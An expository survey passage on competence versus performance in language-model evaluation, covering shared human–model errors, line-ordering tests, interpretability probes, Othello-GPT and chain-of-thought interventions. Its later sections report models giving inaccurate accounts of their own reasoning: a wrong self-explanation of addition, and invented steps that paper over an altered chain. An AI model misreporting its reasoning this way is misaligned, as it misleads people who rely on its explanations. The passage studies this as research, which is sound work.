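### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives everyday examples. A native English speaker who says "swimmed" still knows how to conjugate the verb, and one who gets lost in a long nested sentence may have run out of working memory. But an English speaker who doesn't understand Mandarin lacks the knowledge to do so.

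In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) define competence for language models as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success "under fair testing conditions". Their 2024 preprint said "ideal conditions" instead. The new wording excludes conditions under which a system succeeds by luck, for instance because the right answers happen to be common tokens.

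Letter counting is the best-known case where a model's failure may not reflect its competence. Models have often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit on perception. Someone who had heard the word but never seen it written would have a similar problem. If they are right, a model that miscounts should do better when the user types the letters separately. This explanation doesn't apply to the mistakes Dai and Fan found in long rows of letters, because commas already separated the items.

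Sometimes a test requires a skill besides the one it is supposed to measure. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Hu and Frank, who asked models which was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Hu and Frank also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences, without asking for a judgement. The second method often gave better results, which suggests that some models could track grammar but had trouble answering questions about it.

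A model can also fail because it has too little computation available. Millière and Rathkopf tested an experimental model that can repeat an internal computation a variable number of times before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to fill in what was too big. With few repetitions it favoured "jars", and with more it favoured "glow sticks". A chain of thought helps ordinary models in a similar way to how pen and paper help a student who can't do a calculation mentally.

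Finally, one process inside a model can interfere with another. Small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, can learn a general procedure while memorised answers still disrupt their output. Their accuracy on new sums improves once further training removes the memorised answers.

Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers routinely look for hidden causes behind models' successes but take failures at face value. Some asymmetry is reasonable. If an ability is general by definition, one counterexample refutes the claim that a model has it, while no number of successes can prove the claim. But a failure is a counterexample only if nothing besides a lack of the ability could have caused it.

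### How broadly to define an ability

Whether a failure counts against an ability also depends on how we define the ability. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem and use belief as an example. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If this discomfort is part of belief, a system that never feels it has no beliefs. If belief requires only making simple assertions, or choosing between actions according to context, a chess computer has beliefs.

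The same problem arises for reasoning. If being able to add means getting every sum right in every notation, nobody can add, but if it only means getting familiar sums right, a table of memorised answers can. Millière and Rathkopf propose judging competence by how general and flexible the procedure is, rather than by whether it resembles the one people use. On this view, a lookup table isn't competent, because it can't handle new sums, but a network could be competent if it used a general algorithm, even one unlike any human method.

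Whether a failure shows that an ability is missing can depend on how the ability is defined, as in a dispute about analogies. Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as seeing that if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO becomes MNQ. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was put in a different order, and took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the altered puzzles require counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly without a program to help them. The models failed at part of analogical reasoning if it includes finding the letter two places on in any ordered list, but if it means only seeing that the last letter moves two places, counting is a separate demand.

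Researchers have to define an ability before they test for it and apply the same definition to people. Otherwise, defenders can narrow the definition after a failure, and critics can widen it after a success. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the failure to hold people to the same standard. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes it as scoring nonhuman performance against "an inflated conception of human competence". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the point to grammar. An evaluator who demands nearly perfect accuracy from a model, but dismisses people's mistakes as lapses, is comparing the model's performance with human competence rather than human performance.

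### Testing the excuses

Critics can reply that the distinction between competence and performance makes claims about a model's abilities untestable. If every failure is a lapse in performance, no result could show that an ability is missing, and we can't predict anything about a model's answers from the claim that it has the ability.

Researchers can often test these excuses, which weakens the objection. For example, infants drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but Firestone suggests that the cause may be poor motor control. When developmental psychologists used puppet shows that required no movement from the infants, the infants looked longer at objects that floated without support, as if surprised.

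The same method can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. To remove that obstacle, researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Firestone concludes that after such a test we can be more confident that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

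Researchers have tested some excuses for language models in this way. One study found that people did better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting. In Apple's Tower of Hanoi experiment, by contrast, giving the models the algorithm didn't help, so difficulty in finding the method couldn't excuse their failures.

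An aid meant to remove an obstacle can also perform the task being tested. A student who uses paper in an arithmetic exam still has to choose each step, but a calculator does the arithmetic for them. Similarly, a program that counts letters removes an obstacle in a test of analogies but supplies the answer in a test of counting.

Song and colleagues distinguish between fundamental failures, which come from the models' design, and inconsistent performance across minor variations. The distinction is useful, but a wrong answer alone doesn't show which kind of failure it is. Millière and Rathkopf think looking inside the model is the most direct way to find out whether an obstacle caused a failure.

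They also consider the objection that interference between processes shows that a model's competence is fragile. They reply that if researchers can isolate a general procedure inside the network, the procedure exists even when something else suppresses its output. This is a good reply to someone who denies that the model has any general procedure, but it doesn't help someone who has to rely on the model, because that person receives only the model's answer.

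### Mistakes that people share

If people make the same mistakes as models, those mistakes can't show that models are unable to reason, unless people can't reason either. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared people with models on 433 short problems about everyday events. Each problem described a situation with one word or phrase missing and offered two ways to fill the gap. The missing part was either the outcome of an event or the cause of a stated outcome.

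After the exclusion of people who failed attention checks or answered too quickly, 142 participants remained, each of whom answered 55 problems. The study also tested 46 models, including 42 open models with up to 33 billion parameters. The other four were GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. The models were prompted to reply with the answer only.

People were right 71% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy varied widely between kinds of problem:

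| Kind of problem | Example | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object | Ali pours water into an empty cup. Is the cup wet or dry? | 92% |
| An action leaves an object unchanged | An empty glass is on the table and Ali fills the sink. Is the glass wet or dry? | 79% |
| Compass direction of a distant place | Chicago is north of Ali, who turns around. Is it now north or south of him? | 64% |
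| Compass direction of a nearby object | A painting is north of Ali, who turns around. Is it now north or south of him? | 58% |

Changing a single word sometimes made both people and models fail. When soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, nearly everyone says the soup gets warmer. When the soup is on the table instead, it should get colder, but people and models often still choose "warmer". In another set of problems, 79% of people got this right for coffee on the table, but fewer than 1% did for stew.

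Inattention doesn't explain these mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan gave a second group of people some problems twice. Someone who got a problem wrong the first time had 3.84 times the odds of getting it wrong again, and people also wrote justifications for their wrong answers. But some of the mistakes may come from reading the problem differently. People expect a story to mention a stove for a reason, so they may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the problems are somewhat ambiguous.

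The strongest models did better than people. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, while Gemma 4 31B, the most accurate of the smaller open models, roughly matched the human average. Gemma 4 12B gave the answers that most resembled people's, though it was right only 61% of the time. Its preference for the right answer correlated with human accuracy at 0.89 across the categories and question formats.

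To find out what produced this resemblance, Studdiford and Lupyan examined the model's attention heads, which carry information between different parts of the text. They replaced a head's activity on one problem with its activity on a slightly different one and measured how the output changed. Changing "painting" to "mountain" should not affect the answer, so a head with a large effect in this case is sensitive to content. A head is sensitive to the abstract relation if it has a large effect when the changed word does alter the answer, as when "north" becomes "south".

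They then switched off each kind of head. Without the content-sensitive heads, the model's answers became much less like people's. Switching off the heads that tracked abstract relations had a smaller effect than switching off the same number of random heads. The pattern held when they combined results from 15 models. They conclude that these models answer like people because of pattern matching, and that everyday human reasoning probably relies heavily on it too.

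The experiment is good evidence about what makes the open models resemble people, but resembling people includes making the same mistakes. It doesn't show that the models lack abstract representations, and Studdiford and Lupyan did find attention heads that responded to abstract relations. They also couldn't examine the models that outperformed people. They suggest that those models may have learned to form abstractions better suited to the task without having more abstract representations, but their experiments don't test this.

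### What shared mistakes imply

Studdiford and Lupyan argue that if we applied the critics' standard to people, we would have to conclude that they don't "really reason" either. In terms of Bayes' rule, the human results raise our estimate of how likely a system is to fail even when it has the ability. If people can reason about soup and still get a problem wrong most of the time, a model's failure on that problem is little evidence against its ability to reason.

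But a critic can accept that people often match patterns in everyday life and still say that they can reason when they need to. Studdiford and Lupyan note that someone who makes one of these mistakes can step back and recognise it. Shared mistakes don't show that models can do this. The resemblance could also come from training, since the models learned from text that people wrote and may have picked up people's usual answers along with their mistakes. Shared mistakes therefore weaken one argument against the models but provide little evidence that the models can reason. They also suggest that people reason abstractly less often than assumed, though not necessarily that people are less able to.

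People don't share many of the models' failures to the same degree, but Grzankowski and colleagues compare one of these failures to the Moses illusion. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people often answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah's ark. The models' failure involves an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave that answer when the riddle said that the mother had died in the crash.

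In both cases a familiar question may trigger a learned answer too quickly, but Grzankowski and colleagues accept that people may be less vulnerable to the altered riddle. In the riddle study by Fascendini and colleagues, people did far better on the altered versions than models without extended reasoning. For these riddles, critics can hold the models to a standard that most people meet.

### Competence across a family of problems

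Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, test an ability on a whole family of problems that follow the same rule. Their method, published in October 2026, generates problems of increasing size and writes each one in several equivalent ways. Let *Cₖ* be 1 if the model answers version *k* of a problem correctly, and 0 otherwise. Competence requires

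C₀ = C₁ = … = C_K = 1

for every problem in the family, at every size. A single wrong answer violates the condition. Passing any finite number of tests doesn't prove competence, because the family contains problems that nobody has tried.

Their main family concerns people standing in a line. The prompt lists comparisons between neighbours in random order, such as "James is in front of Andrew", and asks whether one person is in front of another. The equivalent version states some comparisons the other way round, such as "Andrew is behind James". The lines had between 4 and 1,024 people, with 200 pairs of prompts at each of nine lengths. The models answered with little or no reasoning beforehand.

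| Model | Original version right | Equivalent version right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1% | 89.8% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 94.1% | 87.1% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4% | 72.9% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9% | 71.4% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 70.0% | 72.0% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6% | 53.3% | 33.2% |

GPT-5-mini got exactly one version right on a third of the problems, so it is less robust than it looks from its two accuracy scores, which are very close. If its results on the two versions had been unrelated, it would have got both right about 50% of the time, not much less than the actual 54.6%. Accuracy also fell as the lines grew. With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 was right on 77.5% of the original prompts but got both versions right only 56.8% of the time.

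Some of this inconsistency comes from random token sampling. When Jiang and Zhai sent the same prompt twice, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer 96.4% of the time and GPT-5 did so 93.7% of the time. The models' answers to the original and rewritten versions matched 87.9% and 85.7% of the time, so rewriting the comparisons caused additional changes. Word choice also mattered. When "left" and "right" replaced "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, and it answered "yes" to 78% of questions although "yes" was correct for only half. Qwen3.5-27B did better with the new words.

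Reasoning removed most of the errors. For lines of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 at high effort answered 99.9% of the original prompts and 99.4% of the equivalent ones correctly, compared with 77.1% and 82.6% without reasoning. In a separate test with 2,048 people, it scored 94% on the original prompts and 65% on the equivalent ones. Length may not be the only cause of that drop, because the longer test also used a different way of rewriting the comparisons.

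Jiang and Zhai conclude that even strong models fail their condition, but almost any system would, because a single mistake violates it. A system that was right 99.9% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of answering all 3,600 prompts correctly (0.999³⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03). The study tested no people, but few could sort out a thousand shuffled comparisons without a mistake. Chomsky's notion of competence, by contrast, sets occasional lapses aside. The results are therefore more useful for showing where each model becomes unreliable than for deciding whether it has the ability.

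A model could also pass without the ability to link comparisons. Every question asks about the two people at the ends of the line, and each of them appears in only one comparison. If Heather is in front of someone in her only comparison, she must be first in line, so the model can answer without using the rest of the list. This shortcut works however long the list is, but would fail if the question concerned two people in the middle. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge the shortcut and don't claim that their test measures reasoning over many steps.

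Their training experiment suggests that the model had the ability in some of the cases where it failed. They trained Qwen3.5-9B by reinforcement learning on other relations, and its accuracy on twelve relations outside the training data rose from 61.4% to 87.6%. Only 28 of the 600 training steps produced a signal that could change the model, which seems too few to teach it to order people from scratch. Before this training, the model had answered "yes" to nearly every front-and-behind question in a set of shorter problems, but the researchers could often read the right answer from its internal activity. It had probably been computing much of what it needed without using it in its answers. The model remained unreliable on the longest lines after training, so this explanation doesn't cover all its failures.

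### Base models

A failure is harder to interpret when a model has had only pretraining. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, warn against using these base models to judge whether language models can reason. Pretraining teaches a model to produce likely text, and the correct answer isn't always the most likely continuation. For example, a textbook may show a wrong answer to explain the mistake, and a base model may continue a question in the same way. An evaluator who extracts the first answer and marks it wrong can't tell whether the model was unable to solve the problem or was imitating text that contains a wrong answer.

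Successes can mislead as well. Given "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," a model should conclude that Sam made dinner. It could reach that answer without any logic by writing the name that has appeared only once, followed by the words that came after it. If the second sentence is instead "Sam made dinner", the same procedure produces "Ann had lunch", which doesn't follow.

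Chan and colleagues gave 13 open base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, 7,600 prompts of each form. Most models usually produced the conclusion the copying procedure predicts, whether or not it was valid. A few did so less often on the invalid prompts, but inspection showed that they tended to write other invalid or irrelevant conclusions, such as "Ann had dinner". The results fit a surface procedure very well, though the experiment didn't establish which mechanism the models used. It also didn't include posttrained models, so it can't show whether posttraining removes the pattern.

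Part of the argument depends on what pretraining rewards, which doesn't establish what a trained network computes. There may also be fairer ways to test a base model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which asks where someone will look for an object that was moved without their knowledge. A base model may be unable to answer in the required format but still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. Chan and colleagues could object that this shows only which text is more likely. The objection is weaker if the right answer gets the higher probability across many carefully matched problems that no simple copying procedure could solve.

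Chan and colleagues accept that base models' scores help developers predict how well a model will do after posttraining, but they object to treating base models' errors as limits on language models in general. They give the same warning about research on models' internal structure, because many studies of the mechanisms behind logic and arithmetic examined only base models, and posttraining may change how a model produces its answers.

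## What interventions on activations and written steps have found

The critics' fourth premise is that some internal structure causes the answers and works only where the correlations in the training data hold. Researchers can test both parts by looking inside a network to find out which procedure produced an answer.

### Probes, patches and circuits

For every token it reads, each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, which researchers call activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact from these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

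p = softmax(Wx + b),

where *x* is the list of activations at one layer and token, and *p* gives a probability for each possible value of the fact. The researchers fit the weights *W* and *b* to examples for which they know the value. If the probe is then accurate on new examples, *x* contains the information. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes how Gurnee and Tegmark used probes to read the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical figures from the activations of Llama-2.

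A probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test this, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. In an ablation, they remove what one component contributes, often by replacing its activations with their average over many prompts. In a patch, they replace the component's activations with those from a different prompt. Suppose a model completes "226 − 68 =" with 158 and "21 + 17 =" with 38. The researchers store the activations from the second prompt, then run the first prompt with one component's activations replaced by the stored ones. If the probability moves from 158 towards 38, the answer depends on something that component carries.

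A circuit is a set of connected components that together perform a task. To check a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and calculate

faithfulness = (S(circuit) − S(nothing)) / (S(whole model) − S(nothing)),

where *S* is the score the model gives to the right answer and "nothing" means that they have ablated every component. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model.

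### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line. The trapped discs then change colour, so whether a move is legal depends on the colours of discs all over the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves such as "C4", without giving it the board or the rules.

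After Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because another copy trained without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the activations. The best probe, a small two-layer network, was wrong on 1.7% of squares. On an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, the same kind of probe was wrong on about 26%. To find out whether the predictions depended on this internal board, Li and colleagues edited it as follows:

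1. They gave the network part of a game and let it run as far as one of the middle layers. The probe read the board from the activations at the last move and found, say, a white disc on E6.
2. They chose a new board that was the same except for a black disc on E6.
3. They adjusted the activations in small steps, *x* ← *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*, until the probe read the new board. Here *L* is the difference between the probe's reading and the new board, and α is the step size. The network's weights stayed the same.
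4. They let the next layer run and made the adjustment again, and so on up to the last layer. A single edit was not enough, because later layers also draw on the activations of earlier moves, which still fit the old board.
5. They compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the new board, counting every illegal move it included and every legal move it missed.

The edit reduced the average number of errors in the predictions, judged against the new board, from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game could have contained those boards, yet the network still predicted which moves would be legal on them. This is evidence against the second half of premise 4, at least for this network.

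Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes correctly read 99.6% of the board's squares when they classified pieces as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. Earlier linear probes had seemed unable to read the board because they classified pieces as black or white, which was right on at most 75% of squares. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers misjudged how the network encodes the information.

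This discovery also made the edit much simpler. Nanda and colleagues could turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors. Erasing a disc the same way left 0.02 errors.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account of the network, in which it updates the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that this account is incomplete, because from about the middle of the game the network often had the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so it may be enough to check whether a square is empty and what surrounds it. But editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in late positions, with only 0.112 errors, so the network seems to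 use both the board and some simpler rules.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. The result therefore isn't specific to one network design, but it does depend on millions of examples of a single game with exact rules, which are more uniform than ordinary text.

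### Addition by narrow rules

Arithmetic also has exact rules, and a network can learn a general procedure for it. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small network trained to add whole numbers. The researchers completely verified its method. They then put the small network inside a larger untrained one and trained the combined network on addition and subtraction. It reused much of the addition circuit for subtraction.

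Models that learned arithmetic from ordinary text seem to do it differently. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four base models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used short problems with single-token numbers, such as "226 − 68 =", that the models answered correctly. Patching showed that in Llama3-8B a few components copy the two numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where later layers compute the answer. This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96, and about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these later layers were enough to produce correct answers.

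Most of these neurons followed a narrow rule. One responded to subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of the numbers in that range. Others responded when one of the two numbers fell within a certain range. Each neuron made the right answer slightly more likely, and together they made it the most likely. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums.

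The rules are not surface correlations in the sense of premise 3, though critics can cite them as evidence of shallow structure. Unlike a keyword such as "more", which can point to the wrong operation, they rely on facts about numbers, such as that 158 lies between 150 and 180. But each rule covers a limited range. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with 1,158, so a model would need new rules for larger numbers. A procedure that met Nicholas Shea's standard would run the same way for 158 and 1,158.

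*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Using a method introduced in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, the researchers replace parts of the model with an approximation built from 30 million "features". Each feature is active on only a few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable idea. The researchers trace how the features affect one another on a given prompt, then test the resulting diagram by changing the same features in the original model.

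To add 36 and 59, Claude used two pathways at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. If "near 92" means within five, only 95 fits both. Rules that are each too crude to give the answer can therefore give it exactly when used together.

The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in texts that never mention addition. In one, Claude had to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of a journal. The journal's first volume appeared around 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. The rule covers only one pair of final digits, but it works the same way in a sum and in a citation. This is the kind of independence from content that Shea's standard requires.

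### Two-step recall and the orbit test

Lindsey and colleagues also asked whether Claude takes intermediate steps when it answers a question without writing any. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answers "Austin". It could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or first identified the state as Texas. The diagram contained both routes. To test the second route, the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced.

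These results are good evidence that the mechanisms exist, but they don't show how common the mechanisms are. The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they published the successes. They warn that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

A model can also predict very accurately without learning the law scientists would use. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict where a planet would go next. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have needed few examples to do this well. But the forces it predicted were wrong. The formula that best fit them was not Newton's law of gravity, and it changed from one sample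 of solar systems to another.

The orbit and Othello-GPT experiments tested different things. Li and colleagues tested whether a network uses a representation in the task it learned, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether what it learned carries over to a new task. A network can't reliably find legal Othello moves without some record of the discs, but it can predict orbits without representing forces. Kepler described the planets' paths accurately decades before Newton explained them. The orbit test is therefore strong evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee knowledge of the underlying law. It is weaker evidence that the network learned only surface correlations, since it may have learned a general description of orbits that doesn't involve force.

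### General and narrow mechanisms in one model

The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that general and narrow mechanisms coexist in the same model. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing. It understands the state of the world if it connects concepts into facts and tracks changes. It has principled understanding if it replaces separate facts with a compact rule that covers them all.

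Their example of the first level is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When researchers at Anthropic set this feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge when asked about its physical form. For the third level, they point to small networks that at first only memorise their training examples, then suddenly begin to solve new ones after much more training. The networks usually become simpler internally when this happens.

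Beckmann and Queloz think we should ask which mechanism handles a particular task in a particular model, rather than whether language models as a class understand. They don't claim that the higher levels displace the lower ones, and the evidence from inside the models fits this view well. Othello-GPT seems to combine its representation of the board with simpler rules, and Claude reaches "Austin" both through Texas and directly. In the everyday problems that Studdiford and Lupyan studied, some attention heads responded to content and others to abstract relations.

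If they are right, premise 4 is too simple, because there is no single internal structure that is or isn't enough for reasoning. A model can fail a reworded problem because a narrow rule outweighs a general one that it also has. Useful information can also fail to reach the answer, as Dai and Fan found in counting. But defenders can't infer from one general circuit that the model used something similar on other problems.

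### Whether the written steps affect the answer

Claude's explanation of how it got 95 was wrong. When the researchers asked, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It had learned to explain addition from text written by people, separately from learning to add. A chain of thought, unlike this explanation, comes before the answer, so it could be part of the cause.

Some studies suggest that the meaning of the steps matters little. According to Quanta Magazine, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory showed in 2025 that a model trained on wrong or irrelevant steps did no worse on a formal reasoning task than one trained on correct steps. It learned to write irrelevant steps and then give the right answer. Models trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid ones and still solved the problem. An earlier study from New York University found that strings of dots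 could work in place of a readable chain of thought. Extra tokens let a network do more computation, even if they are meaningless.

These results prove that a network can benefit from steps whose meaning is irrelevant, but not that a model trained on meaningful steps ignores their meaning. To test that, researchers have to change the steps while the model is solving a problem. Quanta Magazine reports that a team from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, did so in 2025 with leading open reasoning models. The team found that between 30% and 60% of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answers to mathematics questions, and that removing half of them barely lowered accuracy.

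This also means that 40% to 70% of the steps had more than a minimal effect. And a step can be useful even if removing it changes nothing. Suppose a model calculates a total twice, the second time as a check. If researchers remove either calculation, the model can still take the total from the other, so each one seems to have no effect.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, found a much closer connection between steps and answers. They used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?" and trained a separate probe for every layer and token to find when each value first became readable. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes' accuracy for the value of A was at most 17.9% before the chain of thought began, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten digits, and reached 100% by the end of the chain. The other eight models, with 3 to 34 billion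 parameters, showed the same pattern.

Kudo and colleagues then patched in activations from a different problem. The final answer changed when they patched the written steps, especially the later ones, but not when they patched the original question, so in these problems the models worked out the answer as they wrote. The researchers had given each model three worked examples in a fixed format, so the result may not hold for the long, loosely organised chains that reasoning models write.

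### Effects on different models and tasks

How much the written steps affect the answer depends on the task and the model. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) replaced models' steps with random ones and recorded how often the answer was still right. DeepSeek-R1 writes a long "thinking" passage and then a shorter set of steps, and the table shows the results of replacing only the shorter set.

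| Task | GPT-4, own steps | GPT-4, random steps | DeepSeek-R1, own steps | DeepSeek-R1, random steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-digit addition | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 27.8% |
| Three-digit multiplication | 81.6% | 4.0% | 99.0% | 65.2% |
| ProofWriter (deduction) | 70.8% | 62.6% | 89.3% | 79.3% |
| FOLIO (deduction) | 68.6% | 63.7% | 79.9% | 63.7% |
| LogiQA (reading and logic) | 68.8% | 68.3% | 80.7% | 74.0% |

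GPT-4 evidently didn't need its written steps to add but could hardly multiply without them, which suggests that steps matter most when a model can't solve the problem in a single pass. DeepSeek-R1 fits that explanation less well, because random steps harmed its addition more than its multiplication. Replacing its long thinking passage had almost no effect as long as the shorter steps stayed the same. The shorter steps probably repeated whatever the answer required, which would be another case of redundancy.

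Fu and colleagues also tested whether a misleading hint in the question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer, changed a model's answer. They counted a model's behaviour on a task as ideal if its answer depended on its reasoning and not on the hint. Behaviour was ideal in 30% of task-model pairs for conventional models and 63% for reasoning models. Among the reasoning models, the figure was 83% for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained with reinforcement learning, and 50% for three smaller models that had only learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output.

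The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers, to isolate its effect. They measured the effect of each change as the share of the model's accuracy it removed. In the base model, the average effect of replacing the steps rose from about 41% to 65% over six tasks, so the link from steps to answer became stronger. In the version that already followed instructions, this effect fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7%. The number of ideal tasks still rose from one to four, mainly because misleading hints had much less influence on the logic problems. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to strengthen the link where it is weak, and otherwise to help by reducing the effect of hints.

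The same training made the second version less sensitive to irrelevant numbers. When such numbers were added to problems from the MATH benchmark, the model lost 39% of its accuracy before the training and about 17% after it. This is evidence that final-answer rewards can reduce reliance on shortcuts, contrary to what one would expect from Chen and colleagues' argument. However, it comes from a very small model, and the link that Fu and colleagues report between ideal behaviour and resistance to irrelevant numbers could be due to chance (correlation −0.68, p = 0.065).

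### Recovery from altered steps

Random steps can mislead a model that must answer immediately afterwards, but reasoning models usually recover if they can keep writing. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They chose 600 mathematics problems that every model could solve, plus smaller sets in science and logic. They interrupted each chain of thought at five points and made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, a false fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued each altered chain eight times.

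In most cases the majority of the eight continuations still reached the right answer. The strongest models, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B, stayed above 99% accuracy even after five successive wrong steps with some reasoning between them. The altered steps still affected the models' responses. After a false fact, for example, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem. Recovery often took a lot of extra writing, and irrelevant paragraphs made the reasoning chains more than three times as long on average.

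The most harmful change was having another model paraphrase the steps without changing their meaning, which lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the errors did. The paraphrases removed most expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check", and the share of sentences expressing doubt fell from 15.3% to about 7%. The models continued in the same confident style, and most of them wrote much shorter chains. This is a kind of brittleness inside the chain of thought, and it shows that wording can influence the answer even when it adds nothing to the argument.

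### Interventions that change the mechanism

A model that detects an altered step may stop relying on it, in which case the intervention has changed the reliance it was meant to measure. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI.

The model added pairs of three-digit numbers in steps. For 111 + 435, it would write 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. When the researchers changed one number, for example from 511 to 611, the next result changed to match only 39.3% of the time on average. When they changed the final sum, which the model only had to copy, it still gave the original answer about half the time, so it must have had another way of reaching that answer.

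When the model could continue freely, it pointed out the mistake and corrected it in 73.3% of the 60 chains that the researchers read themselves. In another 23.3%, it either invented an extra step that led back to the right answer or gave the right answer without explaining the discrepancy. In the remaining 3.3%, it carried the error through to the end.

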